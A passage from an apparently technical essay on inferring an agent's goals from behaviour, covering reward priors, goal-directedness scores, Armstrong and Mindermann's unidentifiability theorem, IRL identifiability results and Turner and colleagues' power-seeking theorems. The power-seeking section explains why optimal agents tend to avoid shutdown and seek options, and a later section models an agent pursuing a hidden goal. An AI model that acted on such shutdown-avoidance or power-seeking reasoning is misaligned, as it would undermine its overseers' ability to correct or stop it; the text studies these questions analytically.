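when m is positive, and the same with a plus sign before the last term when m is negative. Averaging over m, which has a density of (1 + m)/2, gives 61/96. Going to B therefore has a probability of 61/192, and dividing by the 1/4 it has under UPS gives a score G of 61/48, or about 1.27. With rewards only at the exits it was 4/3. The agent hasn't done anything differently.

Potential shaping explains the change, because it can move the reward for entering the corridor to the two exits beyond it, which turns the four numbers into the exit rewards (a, e + b, e + c). The four-number rewards therefore cover the same range of preferences as before, but in different proportions. B and C now share the term e, so they tend to be good or bad together, and A falls between them less often. After the agent has gone to B, the ranking B, C, A has a posterior probability of 57 per cent,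 compared with 50 per cent under the previous prior.

The score for going to B falls if the observer records the agent's walk down the corridor in more detail. Suppose the observer divides the walk into ten steps, each with its own random reward, before the agent can choose between B and C. The sum of these ten rewards then largely determines whether the agent enters the corridor, whatever the exits are worth. The score falls to about 1.13, and it approaches 1 as the same walk is divided into more steps.

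Some features of the prior make no difference. If only the exits carry rewards, any prior that treats the exits alike and gives ties no probability makes their six rankings equally likely, so a perfect agent scores 4/3 whether the rewards follow a uniform distribution or a bell curve. The range of the rewards matters only for an agent that makes mistakes. If all rewards lie between −0.01 and 0.01, a Boltzmann-rational agent with a moderate α chooses almost at random, and the average over rewards predicts its behavior little better than chance.

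### A prior on classes of equivalent rewards

The natural remedy is to put the prior on classes of equivalent rewards, so that a class's probability no longer depends on how often it appears in a particular notation. The observer then needs a way to label the classes. For MCE agents, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes two conventions, from econometrics and machine learning, for picking one reward from each class.

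A common convention fixes the reward of one reference action in each state at zero. In the example, suppose entering the corridor and leaving by C are both worth 0, and the other two rewards are drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1. Going to B then has a probability of 3/8 and a score of 1.5, while going to C has a probability of 1/4 and a score of 1. If the observer makes B the reference action instead, the scores swap. The convention is harmless when the observer only wants to report an estimated reward, but a uniform prior over the remaining rewards favours one exit only because of the choice of reference action.

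A more symmetrical choice is the standard form for measuring distances between rewards, which expresses each reward relative to what a coin-tossing agent would get. After division by their size, all rewards except those that make the exits equal lie on a circle. Going to B gets about 117 of the 360 degrees, so a prior spread evenly around the circle gives it a score of 1.30. This is close to 4/3, but using a reference policy other than coin-tossing would generally change the angles.

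For a perfect agent, one could go further and group rewards by their optimal policy. Ignoring ties, this gives four classes, one for each policy. If the classes are equally likely, every policy scores 1 and the measure can't distinguish between them, as happens with the priors that Lazzati and Metelli propose.

| What the observer spreads evenly | Go to B | Go to C | Take A (would choose B) | Take A (would choose C) |
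|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards at the three exits | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Rewards on all four transitions | 1.27 | 1.27 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| The same, with ten steps before the choice | 1.13 | 1.13 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Rewards relative to leaving by C | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Directions on the circle | 1.30 | 1.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Optimal policies | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Working with classes avoids counting the same goal many times, but it doesn't determine how much weight each class should get, because there are many ways to spread a prior evenly over a circle or a plane. The observer also has to decide how different two goals must be to count as two. Xu and Rivera suggest another scheme, uniform value sampling, which draws a random value for each state and then a random reward consistent with those values. Many rewards fit the same values, so the observer still has to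 choose a second distribution to weight them.

### One exit that matters

So far the score has changed while the observer's account of the goal has stayed much the same. The reverse can also happen. Suppose exactly one exit, chosen uniformly at random, carries a reward, which is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The agent breaks ties at random. This is an extreme case of the sparse rewards that Xu and Rivera use as a stand-in for simple ones.

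An agent might go to B for three reasons.

| Reward | Prior probability | Chance of going to B | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is good | 1/6 | 1 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| A is bad | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/12 | 1/4 |
| C is bad | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/12 | 1/4 |

If A is bad, the agent enters the corridor to get away from it and then has no preference between B and C. If C is bad, the agent has no preference between A and B. The products add up to 1/3, so going to B scores 4/3, as it did with independent rewards at all three exits. All four policies keep their scores.

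But the attributed goals are quite different. With independent rewards, the observer was certain that the agent liked B best. Now there is an even chance that the agent doesn't care about B at all and is only avoiding something else.

The observer can push this as far as they like. Let q be the prior probability that the one reward is positive. The probability of going to B is then

1/3 × [q + (1 − q)/2 + (1 − q)/2] = 1/3

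for every q, so the score is always 4/3. The posterior probability that the agent seeks B is q. An observer who assumes that agents pursue prizes will be sure that this one wants B, and an observer who assumes that agents flee from dangers will be sure that it doesn't. They agree completely on how goal-directed it is.

If any one of the four transitions may carry the reward, the score falls to 1.25. This prior also allows a fourth explanation, that the agent likes entering the corridor, which has a posterior probability of 1/5.

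### Simplicity priors and their language

A prior that favours simple goals seems less arbitrary than an even spread, since people prefer simple explanations in most other fields too. The standard version comes from Ray Solomonoff, who in 1964 proposed weighting each hypothesis by 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length in bits of the shortest program that expresses it. Orseau and colleagues use these weights for their ideal mixture of devices and suggest them for rewards as well. The mixture contains every program d with weight 2^(−ℓ_d), so its logarithmic loss satisfies

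−log₂ M(behaviour) ≤ −log₂ d(behaviour) + ℓ_d

If a 100-bit program predicts the system perfectly, the mixture's total loss is at most 100 bits more than that program's. Orseau and colleagues conclude that the prior's bias soon vanishes as the trajectory gets longer.

This is true of predictions, but a verdict on a short trajectory can still depend on the programming language (in theoretical terms, the reference machine). Suppose the only goals are reaching A, reaching B and reaching C. In one language, the word for B takes one bit and the words for A and C take two bits each, so the goals have weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Going to B then scores 2. In a language with a one-bit word for C instead, going to B scores 1, which is no evidence of a goal.

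Under Solomonoff's prior, the evidence for an agent is limited however long the observer watches, because the mixture of devices includes planners. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, which penalises running time as well as program length, largely removes this limit. But Orseau and colleagues noticed that everything may start to look like an agent if the running-time penalty applies only to devices.

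Suppose a device runs a 100-bit program for about a million (2²⁰) steps. If the prior divides the program's weight of 2^(−100) by its running time, the device description has a weight of 2^(−120). The same system can also be described as an agent whose goal is to do whatever this program does. Stating that goal might take 110 bits, and if its weight isn't divided by the running time, the agent description has a weight of 2^(−110). The prior then favors the agent description by about 1,000 to 1, although it adds nothing to the device description.

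Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing complicated goals more heavily, by giving a goal u a weight of 2^(−2ℓ(u)). The contrived goal then has a weight of 2^(−220) and loses badly to the device. A real goal that takes only 30 bits to state has a weight of 2^(−60) and still beats the device easily.

Xu and Rivera use the factor of 2 only as an example and write it as an unspecified constant λ. In this calculation, any λ above about 1.1 rules out the contrived goal, and any λ above 4 also rules out the real one. An observer could defend several values between these limits, and the choice would change how a system is classified if its goal is neither very short nor very long.

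### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

All these priors concern what the agent wants. Each is used with a fixed assumption about how the agent turns its wants into actions, for instance perfectly or with Boltzmann-rational mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They ask whether an observer could infer both a person's reward and the nature of that person's mistakes, which are systematic as well as random.

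A planner p is any function that takes a reward and returns a policy. It represents all of the agent's rationality and biases. A planner-reward pair (p, R) is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π. The observer already knows π completely, so further observation cannot rule out any compatible pair.

The theorem is that for every policy π and every reward R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that ignores its reward and always returns π. The policy therefore rules out no reward. This is worse than ordinary reward unidentifiability, which an observer can often reduce by watching the agent in more environments.

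The choice of prior also matters to anyone who wants to act on the inferred reward. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy a would-be helper adopts, some reward in the allowed range makes its loss at least half the worst loss any policy could suffer under any reward.

The result isn't very surprising so far, because it assumes nothing about the planner. The paper's main contribution is to show that a preference for simple hypotheses, known as Occam's razor, doesn't solve the problem here, though it usually makes inference possible despite theorems of this kind. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that generates it, and point to three degenerate pairs that are always compatible with the policy. Below are the three pairs for the agent that goes to B, along with an ordinary explanation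 and its mirror image.

| Pair | Planner | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | takes the route to the best exit | (1, 3, 2) |
| Indifferent | goes to B whatever the reward | 0 everywhere |
| Greedy | takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for entering the corridor and for leaving by B, 0 otherwise |
| Anti-greedy | takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for entering the corridor and for leaving by B, 0 otherwise |
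| Ordinary with signs reversed | takes the route to the worst exit | (−1, −3, −2) |

The degenerate pairs are simple because each can be built from the simplest pair (p, R) compatible with π. Running p on R produces π, and a short, fixed piece of code can then turn π into any of the three degenerate pairs. For example, the indifferent planner returns π, and the greedy planner's reward checks whether an action agrees with π. If this extra code takes at most c bits, each degenerate pair is at most c bits longer than the simplest compatible pair.

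If a planner p and reward R are compatible with a policy π, so are −p and −R. Here −p is the planner that does with any reward what p would do with its negative, so −p(−R) = p(R) = π. The two minus signs add only a few bits, so we can't use a simplicity prior to tell whether a person loves something or hates it.

All this requires a language in which basic operations have short codes. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that one could invent a language that gives the right pair the code "0" and everything else an enormously long code. But designing that language would require already knowing which pair is right.

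They also conjecture that any reasonable pair, meaning one that agrees with human judgements about rationality, is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. A reasonable pair has to specify how biased a person is in every situation. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures and even within one person. Nobody has found a simple way to derive biases from behaviour, despite a very long search.

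This conjecture is less secure than the theorem. A reasonable pair may be very complex and still be the simplest way to generate the policy, which is also very complex. The better argument is that a reasonable pair yields both the policy and a full account of the person's biases, so it must be at least as long as the shortest program for both. That makes it substantially longer than the shortest program for the policy alone, unless the biases follow simply from the policy. That seems unlikely, but nobody has ruled it out. The reversed pair doesn't depend on the conjecture and is a serious problem even if the conjecture is false.

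### Consequences for goal-directedness

Armstrong and Mindermann ask which goal an agent has, but their argument also affects whether it has one. To calculate the likelihood of a policy under a reward, an observer who doesn't know the planner has to average over planners:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

The score is undefined until the observer supplies a prior over planners. Suppose every possible planner is equally likely. Then every reward leads to each of the four policies in the original building with probability 1/4. The posterior over rewards equals the prior, so observing the agent's policy doesn't help the observer identify its reward. Every policy also scores 1, so the observer can't use the score to tell whether the agent has a goal.

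Reversed signs reduce the score much less. If the observer is sure that the agent is perfectly competent but doesn't know whether it picks the best exit or the worst, the probability of going to B is still 1/3 under an even prior over the three exits. The score remains 4/3, but the posterior is split equally between B being the exit the agent likes best and B being the one it likes least.

The indifferent pair is a device, because its planner would act the same way under any reward. An observer who includes it in the class of agents counts the same hypothesis as both an agent and a device. The greedy pair relies on a reward constructed to fit the behaviour. It is legitimate to define agents in a way that excludes both pairs, but this requires assumptions about planners and rewards that a preference for simplicity doesn't supply.

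### Replies to the theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann tried two complexity measures that penalise computing time, adding either the running time or its logarithm to the length of the programs. Neither removes the degenerate pairs. The indifferent pair is unaffected because it takes hardly any longer to run than the policy itself. The greedy pair runs the policy inside its reward function and has to check every action against it, but a planner that can read the reward's source code can detect this and run the policy directly.

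Limiting the complexity of only the reward or only the planner doesn't work either, because the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward and the other two pairs have very simple planners. If we require the planner and reward to be about equally complex, a new degenerate pair can meet that requirement by using the indifferent method in half of the states and the greedy method in the rest. Kosoy's measure avoids this problem by also requiring the agent to do well by its goal, which restricts the planners it allows.

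IRL usually restricts the planner, which works if the restriction is correct and, as with MCE agents, tight enough to leave only a potential undetermined. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) studies experts with the same reward but different, unknown discount factors. In most of its test environments, only the true discount factors could reproduce the experts' policies. In a toy environment with two experts, though, every combination of discount factors tried had a reward that fitted perfectly, even though the discount factor was the only unknown in each expert's planner. About 40 per cent of these rewards transferred badly to new tasks.

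Restricting the rewards instead is less effective. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that its analysis of what observers can infer stays largely the same when they already know something about the true reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann favour what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People constantly judge one another's wishes and mistakes, and their judgements often agree. The theorem applies to people too, so they must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions would be enough and that data could settle the rest.

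One possible assumption is about how an agent works internally. In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, Alice has a very strong hand, but Bob bets as if his were even stronger, and she calls. She may want the money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that he will. Both rewards explain the call, even though they are exact opposites.

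If we could read Alice's algorithm, we might find that it estimates her chances of winning from the cards and calls when they are above one half, or that it estimates them from Bob's behaviour and calls when they are below one half. Either finding would settle which goal she has, provided that the variable called "probability of winning" really represents her probability of winning. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this condition is demanding for a brain, whose variables have no names.

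Unidentifiability causes a problem for preferences that it doesn't cause in physics. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares two versions of general relativity that make identical predictions. No observation can change their relative probability, but this doesn't matter because either version gives the right predictions. Two pairs with opposite rewards also predict the same behaviour, but a helper who believed one would steer the agent towards B, and a helper who believed the other would steer it away.

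### Verdicts that survive

In the original building, almost any verdict could change with the prior. Ignoring ties, a perfect agent that goes to B scores above 1 exactly when the prior probability that B is the best exit is more than 1/4. Even priors that look neutral produced scores from 1 to 1.5, so a score of 4/3 shouldn't persuade anyone who doesn't share the prior used to compute it.

Stronger evidence depends much less on the choice of prior. If the weights that two priors give to any reward never differ by more than a factor of c, the resulting marginal likelihoods can't differ by more than c either. In the example with ten rooms, where the agent entered the corridor every time, the evidence for a goal over a coin was 73 to 1 with equal weights on the three exits. Doubling the weight of A relative to each of the others lowers this to 55 to 1, while doubling the weight of B or C instead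 raises it to 82 to 1. An observer would have to give A a prior probability of more than 99 per cent to conclude that the behaviour favours a coin.

The odds between B and C, by contrast, stay the same as in the prior. An observer who thought B fifty times as likely as C before the ten runs still thinks so afterwards.

No reweighting of exit rewards can change the negative verdict on the agent with circular preferences in the building with side rooms. This agent scores 0 under every prior that rules out three equally good exits.

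These results hold only if the class of rewards and the planner stay fixed. Giving every transition its own reward removes the penalty for circular preferences, and treating every possible planner as equally likely removes even the evidence from the ten rooms. MEG has no prior over rewards, but it also depends on the choice of reward class and planner.

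## What can be predicted when the goal is not identified

People usually want to know an agent's goal so that they can predict what it will do in a new environment. Rewards that are equivalent in the observed environment may lead to different behaviour in another, so an observer who has only narrowed the goal to a feasible set can't always predict what the agent will do there. But, as Skalse and colleagues point out, the ambiguity is harmless if every reward in the set leads to the same result.

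### Closing an exit

Suppose a perfect agent has independent, uniformly distributed rewards at the three exits. The observer, who knows the agent's full policy, closes one exit and tells the agent.

| Observed policy | Score G | If A closes | If B closes | If C closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to B | 4/3 | B | A or C, equally likely | B |
| Go to C | 4/3 | C | C | A or B, equally likely |
| Take A (would choose B) | 2/3 | B | A | A |
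| Take A (would choose C) | 2/3 | C | A | A |

The agent with the higher score is less predictable. When B closes, the agent that used to go there is equally likely to take A or C, because half of its feasible rewards rank A second and half rank C second. The agent that took A and would have chosen B has half the score, but it is certain to go to B when A closes. Within one environment, a perfect agent's policy scores higher when it reveals less about the reward, and therefore leaves more of the ranking unknown.

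Some goal-directed agents are still predictable. In the building with two side rooms, the six consistent policies score 2.7, and the observer can infer the whole ranking from any one of them, and so predict those agents whichever exit closes.

The certain predictions in the table hold under any prior that excludes ties, because they follow from every feasible reward. The even odds come from the prior alone. If all four transitions carry independent random rewards, the same behaviour gives a 57 per cent probability that the agent that went to B will turn to C. An observer who has only seen an agent leave by A, without knowing what it would do in the corridor, can't tell whether it will go to B or C when A closes.

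An agent that makes mistakes is easier to predict in this respect. The Boltzmann-rational agent with the reward (1, 3, 2), for example, picks an action four times as often as one worth one unit less. When exit B closes, it chooses between 1 at exit A and 2 at exit C, so it takes C 80 per cent of the time. The observer can work this out without knowing the constant k, which cancels in the new building as it did in the old one.

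All of these predictions assume that the agent plans afresh and hasn't simply memorised its route.

### What most rewards have in common

An observer can also make predictions before seeing any behaviour, if most rewards would lead to the same kind of action. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove that this happens in environments with certain symmetries. They study finite MDPs in which the reward depends only on the state, and define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

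POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

V\*(s) is the best expected return from s under the reward R, and the average is over a distribution of rewards. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't influence. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

We can treat each exit in the building as a final state where the agent stays and keeps collecting the same reward. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and γ is close to 1, the POWER of a single exit is 1/2, the average of one draw, and the POWER of the corridor is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

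The theorems use "most" in a technical sense. A reward function's values can be arranged among the states in different ways. A statement holds for most rewards if, for every reward function, at least as many of these arrangements support the statement as contradict it.

At every discount rate, an action a is at least as likely to be optimal as another action a′ for most rewards if two conditions hold. First, swapping some pairs of states turns every future available after a′ into one available after a. Second, the agent can reach the states in those futures only by taking one of the two actions first. Whenever a reward makes a′ strictly better, swapping the rewards of the paired states makes a strictly better, so arrangements of reward that favour a′ can't outnumber those that favour a. If the agent also can't return to its current state after taking a′, then a leads to at least as much POWER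 as a′ does for most rewards.

The matching has to include timing, so this result doesn't cover the three exits, where B is one step further away than A. Turner and colleagues have a second theorem for agents that maximise their average reward over an endless run, where the delay doesn't matter. It compares two sets of long-run outcomes, D and D′, under two conditions. Swapping pairs of states must turn every outcome in D′ into one in D, and the outcomes in the two sets must share no states with any outcome outside them that could be uniquely best. Then, for most rewards, the agent is at least as likely to end up in D as in D′. If D also contains an extra outcome that is uniquely best for some reward, the same claim with D and D′ exchanged is false.

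In the building, D contains staying at B and staying at C, and D′ contains only staying at A. Swapping A with B matches staying at A to staying at B, and staying at C is the extra outcome. The theorem guarantees only that at least as many rewards favor the corridor as favor staying at A. Here, four of the six rankings put B or C first, so exactly 2/3 of rewards favor the corridor.

Such predictions can still be made after an observation that leaves the goal open. Suppose the corridor has nine exits, the agent goes to one of them, and the observer closes it. The agent's second choice is equally likely to be any of the remaining nine exits, eight of which are in the corridor. The observer can predict with probability 8/9 that the agent will enter the corridor again, but can name the exit with probability only 1/9.

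Turner and colleagues apply the theorem to shutdown. Suppose shutdown puts an agent in one state it can't leave, and the agent could otherwise settle in any of several others. Then, for most rewards, an agent that maximises average reward avoids shutdown. In Pac-Man, for example, the player can reach thousands of long-run outcomes by staying alive and only one by running straight into a ghost.

### Objections to the power-seeking theorem

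Real agents are rarely optimal, and they often can't observe the full state of their environment. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this and expect their conclusions to generalise, but they haven't proved that, and one of their examples shows how they could fail to. An agent can go left, where half of its actions lead to one final state and half to another, or right, where there are three final states, two of which each require one particular action out of 10 to the power of 10¹⁰. An optimal agent has more options on the right, but an agent that learns by trial and error will never find those two states, so in practice it has more options on the left.

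An action that leads to more POWER is not always more likely to be optimal. Suppose one door leads straight to exits B and C, and another leads to a hall with exit A and a longer route to B and C. With rewards uniform between 0 and 1, the hall has a POWER of 3/4 and the direct route 2/3. But an agent that discounts even slightly will choose the hall only if A has the highest reward, which is true for a third of reward functions. Turner and colleagues use a similar environment to show that optimality does not by definition imply power-seeking.

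A more serious problem for prediction is that the theorem counts every arrangement of rewards equally. This makes sense if the observer has no reason to expect the highest reward in one place rather than another. But Turner and colleagues point out that people who design AI systems usually try to specify a good reward, so some arrangements are much more likely than others. If someone has trained the agent to leave by A, knowing that most other rewards would have sent it into the corridor doesn't help predict what it will do. Turner and colleagues reply that it may be hard to find a reward that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. That may be true, but it is a claim about how people design rewards, which can't be established by counting arrangements.

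The count also depends on what the observer treats as a separate outcome. Suppose exit A opens onto a yard with three benches, and each bench is a final state with its own random reward. Three of the five final states are then beyond A, so 3/5 of rewards lead the agent away from the corridor. An observer who counts A as a single outcome will predict that the agent takes the corridor.

### Known goals and unknown beliefs

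So far the observer has been unsure about the goal but has assumed that the agent knows its way around the building. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) considers the opposite case, in which the observer can see how much utility each decision produces but doesn't know the agent's world model, the causal mechanisms it uses to work out what its decisions will lead to.

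The agent is assumed to choose whatever has the highest expected utility according to its model. It is also assumed to be grounded, meaning that its model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the environment where the observer has watched the agent. After the environment changes, the agent is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one.

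In the main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments. Four patients in ten have blood pressure at a certain level. All of these patients recover under treatment 1, and half recover under treatment 0. A second drug now brings everyone to that level. Because the agent is grounded, its beliefs about the first four patients are settled. But nobody has seen how the other six respond to either treatment at the new blood pressure, so the agent may believe anything about their response.

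In the agent's model, treatment 1 might therefore cure anywhere from four to ten patients, and treatment 0 anywhere from two to eight. Compared with treatment 0, treatment 1 might cure anywhere from four fewer patients to eight more. Bellot and colleagues construct two models that agree with everything the observer has seen. In one, treatment 1 cures 80 per cent of patients and treatment 0 cures 20 per cent. In the other, treatment 1 cures 40 per cent and treatment 0 cures 80 per cent. So the observer can't tell which treatment the agent will choose, even knowing exactly what the agent wants.

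The general condition compares the worst case for one decision with the best case for another. When the agent has no other information about the patient and the utility is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the observer can rule out decision d\* exactly when some other decision d satisfies

P(z and success | d) > P(z and success | d\*) + 1 − P(z | d\*)

where z is the value that the change imposes and all the probabilities come from the old environment. The left side assumes that d fails for everyone who didn't already have z, and the right side assumes that d\* succeeds for all of them. The more common z was before the change, the easier the condition is to meet. With the same recovery rates, the observer could rule out treatment 0 if more than two thirds of patients had already had that blood pressure.

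Observing the agent in several environments tightens these bounds. If the agent learns only that something about blood pressure will change, the observer can't rule out any decision, whatever the earlier data were. Some information about the new patients helps, but it may still leave both treatments possible, as in a version of the example where 90 per cent of them have the relevant blood pressure.

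Bellot and colleagues then relax their assumptions. If the agent's probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 in total variation, a standard measure of the distance between distributions, the lowest possible advantage of treatment 1 falls from −0.4 to about −0.55. If the agent ignores small differences in utility, one decision must beat the other by a corresponding margin before the observer can rule anything out.

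The analysis also covers an agent that pursues a hidden goal related to the observed one. Suppose that whenever a patient recovers, the agent counts this as a success with a probability of at least 0.9. The lowest possible advantage of treatment 1 is then −0.64. With no known link between the two goals, it is −1, the lowest possible value, so the observer can't predict anything.

Unlike IRL, this calculation doesn't use the agent's choices as evidence of its hidden goal. Those choices wouldn't help in this example. Even if the agent preferred treatment 1 before the change, that preference could have come entirely from the six patients whose blood pressure was different, and it could reverse once the drug had changed their blood pressure.

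The results require data on the effects of every decision, so the agent must have tried each of them. This requirement is demanding for a perfect agent that always does the same thing. Bellot and colleagues show that, even with such data, no behaviour can reveal whether an agent believes its decisions are fair, in the sense that a person would have fared equally well had they belonged to a different group.

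### Narrowing the feasible set

An observer who needs better predictions can watch agents with the same reward under different conditions. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, proves that two sets of conditions can be enough for MCE agents whose α is known. A single policy leaves one number undetermined for each state, the state's value, because an observer can't separate an action's immediate reward from the value of what it leads to later. A second agent with a different discount factor, or in a building with different transitions, weighs the two differently.

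The theorem requires the two MDPs to be value-distinguishing. Let w and w̃ be functions that assign a number to each state. The MDPs are value-distinguishing if

w(s) − γE[w(S′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(S′)] for every state s and action a

is possible only when w or w̃ is constant. The tildes mark the second MDP's discount factor and transition probabilities. If this holds, then either no reward explains both policies or the observer can recover the reward up to an added constant.

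Suppose two Boltzmann-rational agents have the reward (1, 3, 2), which makes the arithmetic simpler. The first doesn't discount, and an observer can infer from its choices that entering the corridor is worth 2 more than taking A. The second has γ = 0.5, and for it entering is worth only 0.5 more. Halving the corridor's value therefore reduces it by 1.5, so the full value is 3. Since B's reward is 1 more than C's, B's is 3 and C's is 2. The observer can also distinguish (1, 3, 2) from (6, 8, 7) by watching the second agent, but not by watching the first. With (6, 8, 7), an agent with γ = 0.5 would usually take A, because A is worth 6 and the corridor only 4.

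One ambiguity remains if the step into the corridor can also have a reward. Adding 5 to the rewards for both actions at the start (taking A and entering the corridor) changes no choice at any discount rate. The building does not meet the theorem's condition because no action leads back to the start. This ambiguity is harmless in any building where no action leads back to the start.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns the condition into a computable test. For each action a, the test places the matrices I − γ₁T¹ₐ and I − γ₂T²ₐ side by side, where T¹ₐ and T²ₐ are that action's transition matrices in the two MDPs, and then stacks the results for all actions. With n states, the observer can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank 2n − 1. If only the discount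 factor differs, it is enough to check that the differences between the actions' transition matrices have rank n − 1 when stacked. The building would pass this check if the agent walked back to the start after every exit, because there would then be two states, and the choice at the start between returning there and entering the corridor would supply the one independent difference required.

In practice, the observer has to estimate the transition probabilities, and small errors can change the rank of a matrix. Cao and colleagues also warn that the recovered reward will be unstable if the equations barely distinguish the two MDPs.

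An observer often doesn't need to recover the reward fully. Rolland and colleagues give a condition under which any reward that explains two experts' behavior will produce an optimal policy in a third environment, even if that behavior doesn't determine the reward.

A single environment can be enough to identify the reward if it offers enough different routes. In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) consider maximum-entropy agents in deterministic environments where every run has the same length and starting state. The probability of a route is then proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so an observer who knows the probabilities can calculate how much more reward one route yields than another. They call this weak identifiability. Under strong identifiability, the observer can also recover the reward of every action in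 every state, up to a constant.

Linear algebra explains the difference between the two. Without discounting, the total reward of each route is the sum of the rewards along it, which gives one equation per route. The original building has three routes and four transition rewards, so the observer can't tell how much of the reward for reaching B comes from entering the corridor. Longer runs with more varied routes give more equations. Cao and colleagues extend the result and show, for example, that it is enough if the agent can wait in its starting state and the run is at least one step longer than the agent needs to reach any state. This assumes that the rewards don't change during the run and that the observer knows any reward for the final state.

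Random transitions can rule out even weak identifiability. If the next state is completely random whatever the agent does, an agent that gets an extra reward of 10 in one state follows the same policy as it would if all states were equally good.

Amin and Singh let the observer design the experiments, assuming that the agent acts optimally and that its reward depends only on the state. They distinguish experimental unidentifiability, which a new environment can remove, from representational unidentifiability, which no environment can remove. If the observer can choose any transition probabilities, a logarithmic number of experiments is enough to remove all the experimental unidentifiability. If the observer must choose from a fixed list of environments, picking the most informative one each time comes close to the best possible result.

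In the example with three exits, a few experiments can reveal a lot about the agent's reward. The observer can close B to see whether the agent prefers A or C. If it prefers C, the observer can offer it a choice between C and a lottery that leads to B with probability p and otherwise to A. An agent with the reward (1, 3, 2) chooses the lottery when p is above 1/2 and C when it is below. Each test can halve the range of possible values for the p at which the agent switches, so ten tests locate it to within a thousandth. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) likewise uses several tasks to reduce the ambiguity, with the aim of generalising to new ones.

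### What more environments leave open

For a perfect agent, the lottery shows that C's reward is halfway between A's and B's, but it doesn't determine the units. Amin and Singh therefore rescale every reward so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1, which turns (1, 3, 2) into (0, 1, 0.5). They prove that two rewards lead to the same optimal policies in every environment exactly when the rescaled rewards are equal. Since they hold the set of states fixed and the discount factor below 1, adding a constant to the reward never affects behaviour. Cao and colleagues can recover the scale as well, because they take α as known.

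The zero reward is also consistent with the results of every experiment, so Amin and Singh require their method to find the right reward only when the agent isn't indifferent. An observer who works with probabilities can still find evidence against the zero reward. If an indifferent agent chooses at random between two actions, each further choice halves the probability that it will keep matching a real preference by chance.

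Rolland and colleagues prove that some rewards remain undetermined however many experts the observer watches. This happens whenever part of the state changes independently of everything else, including the agent's actions, as the weather or the stock market might. An agent may love rain or hate it, but it will behave the same way if it can't influence the weather and has no exit whose value depends on how it feels about rain. An observer can then predict its behavior without knowing which is true, until someone gives the agent a way to get out of the rain. Restricting the reward to a few chosen features can remove this ambiguity, provided that the true reward depends only on those features.

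More environments don't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of reversed signs either, because the two explanations predict the same behaviour in every building.

All these methods assume that the reward stays the same across environments and that the agent understands each new environment. If B closes and the agent takes A, the observer will conclude that the agent prefers A to C, though the agent may have taken A because it believed C was closed too.
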